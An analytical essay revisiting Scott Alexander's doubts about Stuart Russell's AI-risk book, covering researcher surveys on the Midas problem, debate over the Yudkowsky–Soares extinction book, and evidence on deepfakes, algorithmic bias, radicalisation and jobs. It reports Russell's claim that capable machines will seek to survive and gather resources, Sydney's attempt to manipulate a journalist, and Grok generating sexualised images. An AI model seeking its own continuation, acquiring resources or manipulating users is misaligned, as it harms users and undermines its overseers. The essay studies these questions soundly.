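The question presents Russell's 2014 summary of the Midas problem. He argues that the main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of an objective that may not match human values, rather than "spooky emergent consciousness." He adds that any sufficiently capable machine will want to keep existing and to acquire resources, and ends with the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The survey then asks, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

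In 2016, two thirds of those who answered called the problem at least moderately important. The later results were as follows.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | 9% |
| A moderately important problem | 24% | 32% |
| A very important problem | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited, though not all of them received every question. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, a 15% response rate, and 1,322 of them answered this question. The share who thought the problem was at least moderately important rose to 82% in 2022 and 86% in 2023, but the share who considered it one of the most important problems in the field fell between those two years.

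People who already worried about AI may have been keener to take part in the survey. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only about 10% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or no thought put the same median probability, 5%, on AI causing human extinction or something similar. This doesn't rule out bias, but it makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the results.

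Russell's summary doesn't mention deepfakes, biased algorithms or lost jobs, so most of these researchers accepted his argument without an appeal to present-day harms. That doesn't show that the public would. The question also names Russell, so some respondents may have deferred to him. We can't attribute the rise since 2016 to the book either, because much else happened in AI over those years.

Researchers were less convinced that working on the problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. In the 2023 survey, 31% said it was more valuable, 30% said less and 39% said about the same. Present-day harms might supply the urgency that this argument lacks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the survey also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread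 of false information, such as deepfakes, came top, and 86% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern, just behind bias that makes unjust situations worse. So Russell was starting from things that AI researchers also worry about, though their concern doesn't prove that the harms are real.

The same survey included a small experiment relevant to both Alexander's worry and Dihal's. It asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks. Half of the respondents saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found that mentioning this present-day harm made no difference to the answers. But one extra item in a list is a much weaker intervention than a whole chapter, and the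 respondents were experts.

Experts may also be the audience most likely to notice an exaggeration. In 2023, 55% of the experts surveyed thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A frightening story about deepfakes probably won't persuade someone who believes that.

A 2022 pilot study had similar results. Twenty-eight machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* came first overall, followed by pieces by Vael Gates and Sam Bowman, then Russell's 2014 essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* and a piece by John Schulman. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why AI might be hard to control ranked lower, and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from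 power-seeking AI came last. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted empirical evidence and more material from people who worked in AI.

These complaints favour Russell's habit of starting with real systems, if he describes them correctly. But the study had few participants, and it measured whether they liked and agreed with the pieces, not whether they changed their minds. Some of the popular introductions also said less about extinction, and people may have agreed with them more because those pieces claimed less. If so, this is the same gap Alexander saw in effective altruism between the topics used to draw people in and the real ones.

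None of this tests his main fear. Testing it would require following people after a prominent warning had failed and checking whether they believed the next one from the same source.

### A book that begins with extinction

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares took the opposite approach to Russell's in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Clara Collier reports in *More Was Possible* (2025), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that Alexander recommended this book to general readers too, as did the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, although they disagreed with some details and were much less certain of its main premise.

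Collier also worries about superintelligence, but rejects the idea that anything that draws attention to the risk must be good. The right policy depends on how AI might take over. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier argues that this proposal follows from very specific beliefs, such as the belief that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that no other system can monitor or counter. A reader who was alarmed but learned nothing more might support the policy without knowing that it depends on these beliefs.

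The book also relies on present-day AI more than its title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how AIs can grow into alien shapes with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Collier objects that jealousy is not very alien, and that developers have largely fixed the problem, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and was almost never openly hostile. Collier agrees that the fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks anyone who argues from present failures should also mention present solutions. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so even authors who begin with extinction end up arguing from existing machines, and they can be just as selective about them.

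Alexander was nervous about Russell's book even though he shared its conclusion, and he later recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* despite doubting its premise. His remark about the weather suggests a way to defend both judgments. He thought the evidence contradicted some of the present-day alarms, whereas nothing had ruled out Yudkowsky and Soares's premise, and their title states the book's most extreme claim openly. But a claim that nobody has refuted can still be poorly argued. Collier cares less about whether the book raises awareness than about whether its arguments are solid, and concludes that they are not.

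## What became of the present-day harms that Alexander doubted

Alexander's worry about crying wolf matters only if some of the alarms he doubted were false. Most of his evidence was against newspapers and think tanks, so he could be right about them and still be unfair to Russell.

### Deepfakes

Alexander searched for "deepfakes" and found headlines about an "information apocalypse", along with a Brookings scenario in which a fake video sets off a nuclear war. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that deepfakes had so far brought "no consequences worse than a few teenagers using them to make pornography". He also couldn't see why a forged video should be worse than a forged photograph or memo. He thought people would just laugh at a faked sex tape of a politician, as they would at a Photoshopped picture.

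Russell worries about politics. He imagines faked phone footage of a senator taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer, and warns that such content can create unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened. He offers some comfort, since hardly anyone wants to be lied to and people of all parties have a reason to adopt tools that expose fakes. But he doesn't discuss sexual images, which Alexander dismissed as "the expected outcome of every technology ever".

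Those images were already the main use of deepfakes. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), published four months before the review, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. All the victims it found in the pornographic videos were women. A fake can humiliate and silence someone even if nobody believes it. In 2018 somebody circulated a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who ended up in hospital with palpitations and later wrote that she had begun to censor herself.

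The technology has since become much easier to use. A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. When the child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% said someone had made such an image of them. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and some of the adults may have consented.

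Politicians are targets too. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But they found only eight members, all women, in actual manipulated images. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait, and many of the remaining traces were old search results that may never have led to an image. The audit didn't measure damage to anyone's career, so Alexander could still be right that these fakes rarely discredit a politician, though they can do other kinds of harm.

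The EU has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make such images, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition means the ban can also cover general-purpose image generators. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces it to the negotiating position that EU governments adopted in March 2026.

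So far the ban has changed little. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest sites were still online the day it took effect. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the ten leading sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The number of visits isn't the number of users or victims, but it is far more than a few teenagers would make.

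Fraud is the best test of Alexander's question about memos. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that criminals had imitated an executive's voice, apparently with AI, and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company. The account came from the company's insurer. A much larger case followed in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, after a video call with fake versions of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Police said the employee had suspected that the original message was a scam, but the call removed those doubts. The case shows why a criminal would bother with forged video when a forged memo isn't convincing enough, though it doesn't show how common such frauds are.

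The evidence on political deception supports Alexander's doubts much more strongly. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented made-up political scandals to Americans as deepfake video, audio or text. The video deceived nearly half of the people who saw it, but the audio and text deceived about the same share, almost exactly as Alexander had predicted.

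Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no deceptive intent in half of their cases, and thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared to catch the leader of a liberal party discussing how to rig the vote, and his party lost. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*, argue that nobody has shown the recording changed the result. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin reported that the candidate Catherine Connolly was withdrawing. She won with 63% of the vote. A fake could still change the result of a very close election, and this would be hard to prove afterwards.

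### Algorithmic bias

Alexander thought the most popular examples of biased algorithms amounted to the complaint that algorithms fail to satisfy several conflicting definitions of "unbiased" at once, which humans can't do either. He had never seen anyone prove that algorithms are generally more biased than people, and he recommended a satirical essay that applies the standards people set for machines to human judgement.

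Suppose a court uses a tool that labels defendants as high or low risk. Two groups of 100 defendants have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group goes on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 75 | 25 |
| Reoffend, among those labelled high risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Reoffend, among those labelled low risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
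| Labelled high risk, among those who don't reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

The tool is fair by one definition, because each label means the same thing for both groups, but very unfair by another, because people in group A who will never reoffend are about four times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in the other group. The court could set a stricter threshold for group A, but then the same label would mean different things in the two groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the base rates are equal or the tool's predictions are perfect.

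Russell also writes in the book that the definitions can't all be met at once and that enforcing them lowers accuracy. He blames most bias on the data rather than on malicious companies. His example is a 2015 magazine report that the first woman in Google's image results for "CEO" was a Barbie doll, twelve rows down, and he adds that later results were better. Alexander's complaint therefore applies more to the press than to Russell.

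But his theory doesn't explain every serious case. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that chose American patients for extra medical help. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Less money was spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the black share of those chosen for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

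That was a small Midas problem, not the result of a conflict between definitions, and it supports Russell's main argument better than his Barbie example does. It appeared a few weeks after his book and three months before the review.

Alexander's comparison of algorithms with people was better supported. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of bail decisions in New York City to simulate replacing judges with an algorithm. In the simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But real judges would be free to ignore the algorithm whenever they disagreed with it.

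Language models have made the comparison harder. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had several models score about 361,000 made-up CVs with randomly assigned names. The models favoured women and marked down black men with the same qualifications, which the authors estimate would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports that, in about 83,000 fake applications to human employers, a distinctively black name reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The two studies measure different outcomes, so their results can't be ranked, but the models don't look dramatically worse than the people they might replace.

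Machines may not replace human recruiters, however. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them up to 90% of the time. A company that adds a biased machine to its hiring process can therefore make its human staff more biased too, an effect left out when machines are simply compared with humans. A single popular model could also repeat the same bias at thousands of employers.

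### Radicalisation

Alexander cited a study which found that using social media did not increase support for right-wing populism. He also mentioned recent studies suggesting that YouTube's recommendations didn't radicalise viewers and might even do the opposite. He cautioned that correlational studies are weak and that some people thought YouTube's older algorithms had been much worse.

Russell was not careful in describing the political harms of algorithms. He argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to change its users' preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with extreme views are easier to predict. He writes that the consequences "include the resurgence of fascism" and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. His only concession is that the algorithm may have had "a helping hand from some humans". Alexander credited Russell with appreciating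 most of the objections, but there is little sign of that in this passage.

One of the YouTube studies Alexander had in mind was probably *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019), in which Ledwich and Zaitsev found that recommendations steered viewers towards mainstream channels. Critics pointed out that Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected the recommendations without logging in, so they never saw what the algorithm would show someone with a history of watching extreme videos.

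Later, better studies mostly agreed. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the older algorithms, and found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to far-right videos. Viewers often arrived from other websites, and their tastes on YouTube matched what they read elsewhere. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,181 people and found that most viewing of such channels came from a small group who already held resentful views about race and gender.

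Those studies show what people watched, but not how it affected them. Liu, Hu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube for *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) and randomly assigned nearly 9,000 people to more balanced or more slanted recommendations. The slant changed what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions. The exposure was short, so opinions could still drift slowly over years.

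Field experiments on other platforms are less reassuring. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users' political attitudes barely changed. This result seems to support Alexander's doubts, but the findings of Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* weaken that support.

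Researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, much as on Facebook, but turning it on moved users' views on some political questions in a conservative direction. The likely reason is that the algorithm introduced them to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following afterwards. So an experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss the influence it has already had.

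Even this is much less than Russell described. The users became somewhat more conservative on particular issues, but they didn't change party or become more hostile to the other side. And no one has shown that an algorithm makes people extreme in order to predict them better.

A weaker version of Russell's claim has support. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts X's algorithm selected with the posts people would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more angry posts attacking the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. An algorithm designed to maximise engagement was giving people something they didn't want, which is all Russell needed for his argument.

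### Jobs

Alexander doubted that automation was destroying jobs. "Although it seems like it should," he wrote, "the evidence continues to suggest that it isn't." He added that most explanations for this implied it might not do so in the near future either. American unemployment was then about 3.5%, close to a fifty-year low. However, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) had found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the parts of America that adopted them. These losses were local, and Alexander was right about the economy as a whole.

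Russell admits that he is "by no means qualified to opine" on a question for economists, and says attempts to measure the overall effect of automation are generally inconclusive. He uses house painters as an example. Wider brushes make painting cheaper, so at first more people want their houses painted and more painters are hired. Once nearly everybody who wants a painted house has one, better tools reduce the number of painters needed. He expects most industries to end up in that second stage.

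Russell is less balanced when he cites the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons, who found that employment fell in industries where productivity rose. They also found that growth in other industries more than made up for the lost jobs. Russell mentions this possibility a few lines later, but he doesn't say that the same economists had found evidence for it.

His specific predictions were better. He listed routine programming and customer service among the jobs at risk when language models could do neither. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of young workers in those occupations had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

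Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. They didn't find that AI was pushing large numbers of people out of work. The gap could open without any dismissals if companies hired fewer beginners.

The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), also found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. Interest rates rose sharply in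 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so beginners would have had a harder time finding work even without AI.

None of this makes Alexander's claim wrong about January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. His suggestion about the near future is more doubtful, at least for people starting their careers.

### Which of his doubts held up

| Alexander's claim | On the evidence of January 2020 | By December 2026 |
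|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes had done nothing worse than teenage pornography | Mistaken | Mistaken, and by a much wider margin |
| Forged video is no worse than older forgeries, in fraud | Unsettled | Mistaken in at least one very expensive case |
| Forged video is no worse than older forgeries, in politics | Unsettled | Borne out so far |
| Nobody has shown that algorithms are in general more biased than people | Borne out | Still borne out, though biased models can influence the people who use them |
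| YouTube's recommendations don't tend to radicalise viewers | Unsettled, because the studies were weak | Mostly borne out |
| Social media doesn't push people towards right-wing politics | Unsettled | Unsettled, with evidence against it on X |
| Automation isn't destroying jobs | Borne out | Borne out for total employment, unsettled for young workers |
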